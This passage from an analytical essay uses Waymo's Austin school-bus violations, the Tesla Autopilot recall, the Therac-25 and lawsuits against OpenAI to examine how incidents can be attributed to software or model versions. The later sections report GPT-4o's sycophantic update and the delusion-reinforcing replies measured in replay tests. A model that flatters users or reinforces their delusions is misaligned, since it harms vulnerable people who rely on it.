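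News reports date Waymo's school bus fix to 5 November, 17 November or December. According to Waymo's filing, the release reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, which resolves most of the disagreement. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district about "certain software updates", according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The company announced a recall in early December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so no further update was required. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* gives 11 December as the completion date, which would wrongly put a 1 December violation before the fix.

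The staged release also makes the violations in early November hard to attribute to a software version. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter, and the district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The last of the five was on 14 November, three days before the release was complete, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

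Knowing which software each car was running would make those five violations much more informative. Suppose updated cars accounted for half of the encounters with stopped buses in those days. If the update made no difference, the chance that all five violations involved cars with the old software would be 1 in 32. Both groups of cars would have been on the same streets in the same week, so confounds would affect this comparison much less than one between autumn and winter.

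### Whether violations became rarer

Waymo cars passed Austin school buses again on 1, 11, 12 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24. (FOX 7 Austin gives 13 December instead of the 12th, but the 13th was a Saturday.) Another violation on 14 January probably raised the total to 25, the number of tickets Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 9 March.

The table compares violations per school week before and after the fix. It assumes that schools closed for a week at Thanksgiving, two weeks at Christmas and two Monday holidays. The last row extends the post-fix period to early March.

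| Period | School weeks | Violations | Per week | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November | 13 | 19 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 18 November to 13 January | 5.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.66 (0.19 to 1.8) |
| 18 November to 6 March | 12.4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.33 (0.11 to 0.86) |

By mid-January the rate had fallen by about a third, but the interval runs from an 80% fall to an 80% rise, and the p-value is about 0.5. The district was right that violations continued. Nobody could tell from the count whether the fix had helped a lot, a little or not at all. An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate would require about 31 school weeks under each version, almost a full school year.

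Even a complete repair of the recalled fault would not have stopped every violation. At the autumn rate, about 7.6 violations would have occurred in those 5.2 weeks if the fix had done nothing. If it had removed only the recalled fault, about 2.8 would have occurred, based on the 7 violations that Waymo did not link to the fault. There were 5, and chance could easily explain the difference from either estimate.

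Over the longer period, which adds seven weeks and only one more violation, the interval no longer includes 1, so violations very probably became rarer. The November release may not be the reason, however, because the timing suggests that something changed in January or later. Between 18 November and 14 January there were 6 violations in 5.4 weeks. At that rate, there should have been about eight more by 6 March, and the chance of none is below 1 in 1,000. That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the dividing date comes from the data.

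Several other changes may have contributed to the improvement. Waymo had tested two cars with seven of the district's buses in December, and its chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that the company had already incorporated some further fixes. Waymo could also have given its remote staff new instructions or changed its routes near schools. A deployer that compared only the autumn and spring totals would probably credit the November release with all of the improvement.

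#### Encounters with buses

School weeks are a crude measure of exposure. The number of violations depends on how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped school bus, which can change with fleet size, routes and operating hours. If encounters per week were 30% higher after the fix, the ratio of 0.66 per school week would fall to 0.51 per encounter.

Human drivers could serve as a comparison group, because the same cameras record them. The district issued more than 7,000 tickets between August and mid-January. If human violations also fell by a third in the weeks after 17 November, the likely cause would be something other than Waymo's software, such as fewer bus journeys or broken cameras. Weekly ticket counts would be enough to check this.

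The district's police made a different comparison with human drivers. About 98% of the people who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second one, while Waymo got 24 tickets. That comparison is unfair to Waymo as a measure of risk because Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, but it does illustrate a real difference. Although a ticket may teach one person to stop, a fault in shared software affects every car until the company changes it.

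The district also asked Waymo to suspend service during school travel hours, but Waymo declined (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). A suspension would have protected children immediately, but it would also have brought the incident count close to zero whether or not the new software worked. Anyone evaluating the fix would have had to exclude those weeks.

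### A wrong answer on 12 January

The best documented violation after the fix did not follow the pattern in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars. Another human driver went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A car behind it followed, and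 nobody was hurt.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the investigators, who have not yet determined the probable cause. The agent's wrong answer was clearly one cause, because the car had stopped and moved only after receiving it. But the car would not have needed the agent's help if its software had recognised the lights with confidence. It also would not have moved if it had been designed to stay stopped for an extended stop arm regardless of the agent's answer.

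The district's cameras would record this violation in the same way as one from October, although the causes differ:

| | Recalled fault | 12 January |
|---|---|---|
| First response | The car slows or stops for the bus | The car stops for the bus |
| What goes wrong | It concludes that it is in the way | It asks for help and gets a wrong answer |
| Possible remedy | Give stopping for the bus priority | Better recognition of lights, or better checks on answers |

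Waymo gave another explanation for the September 2025 incident in Atlanta that led to the federal investigation. It told NewsNation's affiliate that the bus had blocked a driveway the Waymo car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign weren't visible. An investigator who has only the total number of incidents can't separate these causes, and could miss a successful fix for one because the others were still causing incidents.

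An update can also replace one kind of failure with another. If it stops a car from driving off when the software classifies the car as being in the way, the car will wait longer and may ask remote staff for help more often. If staff answer 1 question in 100 wrongly, 200 extra questions would cause about two extra violations. There is no direct evidence that this happened in Austin. Checking would require the number of questions before and after the update and the share answered wrongly.

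### The federal query into Waymo's fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin, by contrast, 6 of the 25 violations reported by March came after the fix. NHTSA's total may include other cities and incidents that never led to a ticket.

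Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it lowered the incident rate, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose NHTSA's count covers the 13 school weeks before the fix and about 35 after it. With no change in the rate, 73% of incidents would fall in the later period. Slightly more than half would still fall there if the fix had cut the rate by 60%. Growth in Waymo's fleet would raise the later period's share further.

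NHTSA marked the total as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no tickets since March. If that is true of Austin, and the cameras and the district's rules stayed the same, the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week almost certainly didn't continue, because even ten school weeks without a violation would be extremely unlikely at that rate.

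Even then, NHTSA would still have to judge whether the November 2025 release was an adequate remedy, although parents in Austin mainly care whether today's cars stop. The release could have been inadequate even if later changes solved the problem.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In 2024, NHTSA examined whether a software update had fixed a safety problem with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to pay attention. An earlier NHTSA investigation had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 with software changes meant to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains that the regulator opened a query covering about 2 million vehicles in April 2024, after it found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software.

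The remedy did not prevent those crashes, but it is unclear whether it made crashes rarer, because NHTSA's documents opening the query gave no mileage for cars with the remedy.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) asks Tesla for the data needed to work out how an Autopilot update affected incidents. It requests weekly miles on Autopilot with the update, on Autopilot without it, and with Autopilot off, as well as the dates when Tesla sent the update to each car and when the car installed it. Owners who install updates quickly may be more careful drivers. Comparing cars by the date Tesla sent the update, rather than the date the car installed it, would reduce that bias, much as comparing workspaces by their default model does for chatbots.

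#### A remedy that drivers could turn off

A car could have the new software without having every part of the remedy switched on. Normally, a driver who accidentally turned the wheel could cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. The recall added an option that made both switch off together, so that the car would slow down noticeably and alert the driver. Owners of existing cars had to find this option in a menu, and NHTSA's testers were able to change the setting while driving.

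This affects how to read the 20 crashes:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Car hit something or someone in its path | 9 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 6 |
| Driver accidentally cancelled steering but not cruise control | 5 |

The five crashes in the last row are the kind the option was meant to prevent, so the drivers probably had it turned off. If so, the crashes are evidence against leaving the option off by default, but not evidence that it fails when it is on. An investigator studying the recall as people used it should still count them. An investigator studying the option should compare cars by whether it was on, and allow for the possibility that cautious drivers are more likely to choose it.

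Other updates complicate the comparison. Outside the recall, Tesla released one update to reduce crashes on wet roads and another to address high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. A later fall in slippery-road crashes could come from the first update rather than the recall remedy. Tesla also changed the sensitivity of the attention checks that the recall had introduced, so cars "with the remedy" ran more than one version of it.

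#### The track test

NHTSA also tested the warnings at its research centre. With the driver-monitoring camera covered, the testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the sequence of warnings began.

This test doesn't rely on crash counts or mileage, and weather, traffic and publicity can't explain the result, so it is stronger evidence about the timing of warnings than the 20 crashes are. If warnings start no sooner after the update, it can't prevent crashes through earlier warnings, at least when the camera is covered. But the recall also introduced larger alerts and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Those changes could reduce crashes even if the first warning came no sooner, and a short session on a test track would not measure the effect of a suspension.

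### Software versions in federal records

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the details that Austin's count lacks (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency requested the exact software version in each school bus incident, the time of any request for remote assistance, and the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus. It also requested the date of every relevant software change and the vehicles that received it. With complete answers, the agency could calculate violations per encounter for each version and separate out the incidents in which a person gave the car wrong advice.

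The public may not see those answers. In another investigation, NHTSA also asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, and at least one answer appears blank in the copy NHTSA published. Confidentiality may protect a company's trade secrets, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating the regulator's analysis.

Researchers could try to infer the software version from the car's identity and the date, but this is difficult because the public copies of federal crash reports hide part of the vehicle identification number. In one report from December 2024, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the visible part matches 64 Waymo cars. During a staged release like the one in November 2025, some of those cars could have the old version and some the new.

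## From a change in rates to the cause of a single incident

A parent whose child was about to cross the road could not learn from the violation rate for each version of Waymo's software whether the car would have stopped that morning with the earlier version. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, call this kind of question one about the causes of effects, and show that it may have no exact answer even with perfect data on rates.

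### Extra incidents as a share of the total

The usual starting point is the excess fraction, the share of incidents under the new version that are additional to what the old version would have produced:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR = 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the rate ratio. At the shops that switched chatbot versions, the rate rose from 8 to 20 incidents per 100,000 sessions. That is a ratio of 2.5 and an excess fraction of 60%, or 12 of every 20 incidents. If nothing distinguishes one incident from another, it is tempting to give each a 60% chance of being the new version's fault.

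Any error in the ratio carries over to the excess fraction. Adjusting for the rise at shops that had kept the old version lowered the ratio to about 1.9 and the excess fraction to 47%. The 95% interval for that ratio ran from 0.6 to 6.2, so the excess fraction could be anything from zero to 84%.

### Why courts look for a ratio of 2

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the excess fraction passes 50% when the ratio passes 2. In *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about a nerve disorder in people vaccinated against swine flu, a federal court held that a ratio above 2 met the plaintiff's burden of proof on causation, according to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*. Elsewhere, Schachtman Law quotes a passage saying that in California, where many of the chatbot lawsuits are, statistics offered to prove what caused one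 person's illness must show a ratio above 2 to be useful to a jury.

By that standard, a customer suing one of the shops would win with the simple before-and-after comparison and lose with the better one.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in 1988 that the excess fraction is not the share of cases an exposure caused. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* defines the two kinds of case they distinguished. An excess case would not have happened by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is any case that the exposure helped to cause, including one that it only brought forward. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual formula misses the cases brought forward, so it generally understates the exposure's role by an unknown amount.

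Suppose 100 users of a companion chatbot would have a mental health crisis within a year under the old version, and 150 have one under the new version. The ratio is 1.5 and the excess fraction 33%, which would make a plaintiff's case look weak. But if the new version also brought forward 60 of the other 100 crises by several months, it contributed to 110 of the 150, or 73%. The yearly totals would be the same whether it brought forward none of those 100 crises or all of them, so the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

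This matters because, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would have happened later without it. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that the resulting bias favours the defendant. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that proof requires a ratio above 2 only under restrictive biological assumptions.

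How much this matters for AI depends on the incident. A false refund promise happens within one conversation, so an update can hardly bring it forward by months. Acceleration is much more plausible when a coding agent would eventually have deleted something important anyway, or when a user was already becoming delusional.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity. For a model update, it is the probability that an incident would not have happened under the old version, given that it did happen under the new one. If nothing confounds the comparison, this probability (PN) has limits on both sides:

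max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(no incident | old version) / P(incident | new version))

Dawid and colleagues illustrate these limits with a trial in which 30% of headaches disappear within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. The ratio is 2.5, so if Ann took aspirin and her headache went away, the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%. A bigger trial would not narrow that range. AI incidents are much rarer than cured headaches, so their upper limit is practically always 100%.

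The excess fraction is therefore a minimum. It equals the probability of necessity exactly when two assumptions hold:

- **Exogeneity:** nothing that affects incidents also influences which version a session gets.
- **Monotonicity:** the new version never prevents an incident that the old one would have caused.

A randomized A/B test satisfies exogeneity, but no test design can guarantee monotonicity, and model updates usually violate it. GPT-3.5, for example, got better at happy-number questions on average in 2023 but failed some that it had previously got right. Suppose an update raises a chatbot's incident rate from 8 to 12, an excess fraction of 33%. If the new version fixed all 8 old failures and introduced 12 others, it caused all 12 current incidents. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes more generally that the probability of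 necessity can exceed 50% even when the rate ratio is below 2.

Sorting incidents by type can raise the minimum. In the earlier example of a chatbot that got worse at refunds and better at tracking orders, refund incidents rose from 8 to 16 per 100,000 sessions while tracking incidents fell from 8 to 3.2. The overall ratio is 1.2, which gives a minimum of 17%. Calculated separately, the minimum is 50% for a refund incident and zero for a tracking incident, which averages 42% across all incidents after the change. Someone investigating a false refund promise should use the ratio for refunds.

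#### What people's choices can add

Data on which version people choose can narrow the limits further. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who took a drug for his symptoms. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, so the excess fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of patients chose the drug. Of every 1,000 who did, 2 died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who did not.

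The drug killed Mr A, even though it looks protective outside the trial. The 28 deaths per 1,000 non-users amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, which is exactly the rate expected from the trial if nobody takes the drug. Everyone who would have died without the drug had therefore avoided it, so every death among those who took it was due to the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

Tian and Pearl made up these numbers, and real ones would rarely work out so neatly. A provider could still attempt the same calculation if it had tested a new version on randomly chosen users and then let similar users choose between versions, as ChatGPT has sometimes let paid users do. An update that moves everyone to the new version at once doesn't provide this data.

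### Evidence about one conversation

According to Dawid and colleagues, the probability for Ann should take into account everything known about her. Nobody can rerun her headache without the aspirin, but an investigator can rerun a conversation on the old version. In the replay of the support chatbot's false promise, the new version made the promise in 6 of 20 attempts and the old version in 1 of 20. The ratio for this conversation is therefore 6, which gives a minimum probability of 83% that the version change caused the promise, although both numbers are rough with so few attempts.

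The excess fraction is a more sensible basis for blame than the old version's chance of not making the false promise, because it counts only the added risk. Suppose the old version makes the promise 5% of the time and the provider replaces it with an exact copy of itself. The switch changes nothing, so the excess fraction is zero. But if we reasoned from the old version's 5% rate that the incident had a 95% chance of not happening without the switch, we would conclude that there was a 95% chance the switch was to blame.

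Investigators can sometimes use logs to find the cause of an incident without relying on rate ratios. Waymo linked 12 of the school bus violations in Austin to a specific fault, and the NTSB found that the car in the 12 January incident moved after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. An investigator who knew only that violations were more common under one software version would have given each of them the same probability of being caused by that version.

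### Shares that add up to more than 100%

A large excess fraction also doesn't show that models are the primary cause of AI incidents, even if a new version accounts for most of the incidents in a deployment. The hypothetical figures below, in incidents per million sessions, show why. They have the same layout as the earlier table of models and prompts, with a safeguard in place of the prompt.

| | With safeguard | Without safeguard |
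|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 3 |
| New model | 2 | 12 |

In a deployment with the new model and no safeguard, restoring the old model would lower the incident rate from 12 to 3, preventing 75% of incidents. Restoring the safeguard instead would lower it from 12 to 2, preventing 83%. Both shares are correct, even though they add up to 158%.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a model of causation that explains this. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce an outcome, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Taking away any one component prevents the outcome. If the new model and the missing safeguard never prevent incidents, the simplest way to divide the 12 is this:

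| What the incident requires | Incidents | Old model prevents it | Safeguard prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | No | No |
| The new model | 1 | Yes | No |
| The missing safeguard | 2 | No | Yes |
| Both | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The last 8 incidents count towards both shares. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give a similar example with 35 cases of disease among people exposed to smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the cases and removing asbestos 25, which is 86% and 71%. (The published text has 61% for asbestos, apparently a misprint.)

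If the model accounts for 75% of incidents, it therefore doesn't follow that everything else accounts for 25%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the same mistake in some reports on breast cancer, which concluded that 75% of cases had no known cause because the major risk factors accounted for about 25%. Studies that sort incidents into categories get a total of 100% only because they put each incident in a single category. For example, a coder following the rule in the study of incidents involving children would have to put each of the 8 joint incidents under either the model or the safeguard.

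#### One model in many deployments

Rothman and Greenland add that the strength of a component cause depends on how common its complementary causes are. In the example, the new model adds 1 incident per million sessions where the safeguard exists and 9 where it doesn't. If 10% of sessions lack the safeguard, the new model adds 1.8 on average, and if 90% lack it, 8.2, even though the model's weights are the same. A model swap therefore measures the model's effect within a given deployment, and the result may not hold in another.

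Ranking models against deployments also requires the reverse test, running one model in many deployments. In this example, removing the safeguard adds 2 incidents with the old model and 10 with the new one, an average of 6, while switching to the new model adds an average of 5. The safeguard therefore has a slightly larger effect, but a somewhat worse model or a weaker safeguard would reverse the order, so any ranking applies only to the alternatives compared.

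The tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in long conversations come close to varying the model and the deployment separately. Switching models changed the score for negative behaviours by a factor of at least 3.3, while switching between the API and ChatGPT with the same model changed it by a factor of at most 1.7. The model mattered more in that study, but both deployments belonged to the same company. A deployment with human review or a limit on session length might have made a larger difference.

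Live incident counts are a poor way to run the reverse test, because deployers have different customers. A model will probably have more serious incidents in a companion app than in a furniture shop, whatever safeguards either has. Replaying the same conversations on one model with different prompts, filters and tools would be better.

### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The system in which software is deployed can hide a fault in the software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave patients massive overdoses of radiation that led to deaths and serious injuries. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that investigators implicated in the deaths at Tyler, Texas. But according to *The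 Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, physical protections that limited the consequences of the error, whereas the Therac-25 relied on its software.

Comparing the two machines in effect tests the same faulty software in two deployments, and the result points to the missing interlocks as the cause. Correcting the error in the Therac-25 without changing the hardware would have pointed to the software instead. Either adding interlocks or correcting the error could have prevented the Tyler deaths.

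The Therac-20 also shows how a version comparison can miss a fault in a model. If someone had corrected the error on that machine and counted overdoses before and after, the count would hardly have changed, because the interlocks were already preventing overdoses. They could easily have concluded that the error was harmless. Likewise, a deployer with good safeguards who sees no change after a model update can conclude that its own system is safe enough, but the update may still be unsafe for deployers with weaker safeguards.

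### Whether models are the primary cause

People who focus on the model can accept all of this and still argue that changing the model is the best response. If 1,000 deployers use the new model and each has a 10% chance of lacking the safeguard, about 100 will lack it, and the provider may not know which. Restoring the old model would lower the rate at all 100 from 12 to 3 per million sessions without anyone having to identify them. The DelusionEval replays are also good evidence that the model version matters when everything else stays the same.

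People who take the sociotechnical position, which is to look for causes in the whole system of people, software and organisations, have a good answer. Safeguards work against faults nobody has found yet, including those in the next version, as the Therac-20's interlocks did. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents fairly unusual in involving coding errors at all, because most computer-related accidents came from flawed requirements, such as omissions and unhandled conditions. They wrote, in a line Creak quotes, that "most accidents are system accidents". Model weights are also the product of an organisation. OpenAI approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy, so the version change was partly a failure of its review process.

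Natural experiments also can't measure the harm from something that never changes, however great that harm is. Providers replace models every few months and usually announce it, while many deployers have never had human review and so have never removed it. Researchers who rely on version changes will therefore collect many estimates of the effects of models and few of the effects of deployments. They will also miss flaws that every model version shares, so the bias doesn't clearly favour either providers or deployers.

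The evidence does not support a general ranking, and one probably does not exist. In practice, it is more useful to decide what to change first, which depends on cost, speed and who can make the change. For the deployment with 12 incidents per million sessions, restoring the safeguard is slightly better than restoring the old model, and doing both would prevent 92% of the incidents.

### Earlier versions as a safer design

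Courts have to decide individual cases whether or not anyone can rank the causes. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their son Adam. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), their complaint alleges that the company rushed out GPT-4o in 2024 at the expense of safety. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design under both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same two claims.

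California has coordinated many of these cases before one court in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes them as arising from GPT-4o, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the cases in the proceeding. Coordination could help with attribution because a single order could require OpenAI to disclose which version generated each message in all of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private suits followed on 14 October 2026, the same day that eight state attorneys general sued the company.

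In a design-defect case, plaintiffs often argue that a feasible alternative design would have prevented the injury. According to McGuireWoods, the November 2025 suits propose alternatives such as real refusals, better escalation in a crisis, and guardrails already in use elsewhere. In the example above, this would correspond to restoring the safeguard rather than returning to the old model.

An earlier model version would have one clear advantage as an alternative. The company had already run it in the same product, so it could hardly argue that the design was impossible. But the plaintiff would also have to show that the earlier version would probably have prevented the harm. The DelusionEval results show how hard that could be:

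| Alternative to GPT-4o | Delusional replies | Ratio | Excess fraction | Available in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 1.6 | 36% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 3.2 | 69% | No |

GPT-4o's rate of bad replies on the rerun was 50.3%. The later model passes the threshold of 2 but did not exist yet, and the earlier model falls short. A court could not apply the threshold directly to these rates, because they measure bad replies rather than injuries. OpenAI could also argue that an earlier version was worse at other things, such as maths or coding.

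The choice of alternative is partly a matter of policy. Dawid and colleagues cite lawsuits in which governments sought the cost of treating smokers from tobacco companies. The companies could have argued that smoking saves money because smokers die younger, but courts usually refused to hear that argument and compared the real world with one where people live just as long and are healthier. A court in a chatbot case could similarly compare GPT-4o with an earlier version, with the same version plus a safeguard, or with no chatbot at all, and each comparison could give a different answer.

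In long conversations, it can also be unclear which version to replace, because the model may change along the way. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, Adam Raine told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December 2024. He died the following April. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in January and March, so a replay of his last conversation on the December version would start from a history partly generated by two later versions.

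OpenAI can also defend itself without discussing versions. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The attorneys general depend less on showing what caused any one injury. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is making unfounded claims of safety. A rise in harmful replies across all users could be relevant to that charge even if nobody can say which users it harmed.

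There is little precedent so far. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported that the families suing OpenAI were still learning whether the company can be held legally responsible.

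### Later fixes as evidence

US courts restrict the use of a rollback or a safer replacement as evidence that something was wrong with the earlier version. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use such a measure, if taken after an injury, to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid punishing companies for making their products safer. A court may still admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this.

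Rule 407 therefore applies only to injuries that happened before the rollback. Suppose the GPT-4o update of April 2025 harmed one person on 26 April, before OpenAI rolled it back, and the restored version harmed another in June. The first person could not use the rollback to prove a defect, but the second could use it as evidence that OpenAI already knew about the problem of flattery.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance, Fortune reported. In federal court, the Raines could not use GPT-5's release to prove that GPT-4o was defective. But if OpenAI argued that nobody could have built a less sycophantic chatbot, the Raines could use the release to show that it was possible.

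The Raines sued in a California state court, where the rule is narrower. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code excludes later fixes as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability. A plaintiff who claims both negligence and strict liability might therefore be able to use a safer later version as evidence only for the strict liability claim, and the judge would have to explain the difference to the jury.

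These rules apply less clearly to data from a rollback. Rule 407's list of things that a later fix can't be used to prove does not include causation, so a plaintiff could offer the incident rates before and after the rollback as evidence of what caused the harm, but a judge might treat this as another way of proving a defect. Many federal courts also distinguish a fix from the investigation that led to it, so they could admit a company's post-mortem or its replays of old conversations even when they exclude the rollback itself.

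In *Ault*, the court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product unsafe just to keep a fix out of evidence, because it would face many more lawsuits. That reasoning seems right for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. It is less convincing for the internal comparisons between versions that this kind of attribution needs, since a company can fix its model without measuring how much harm the old version did.
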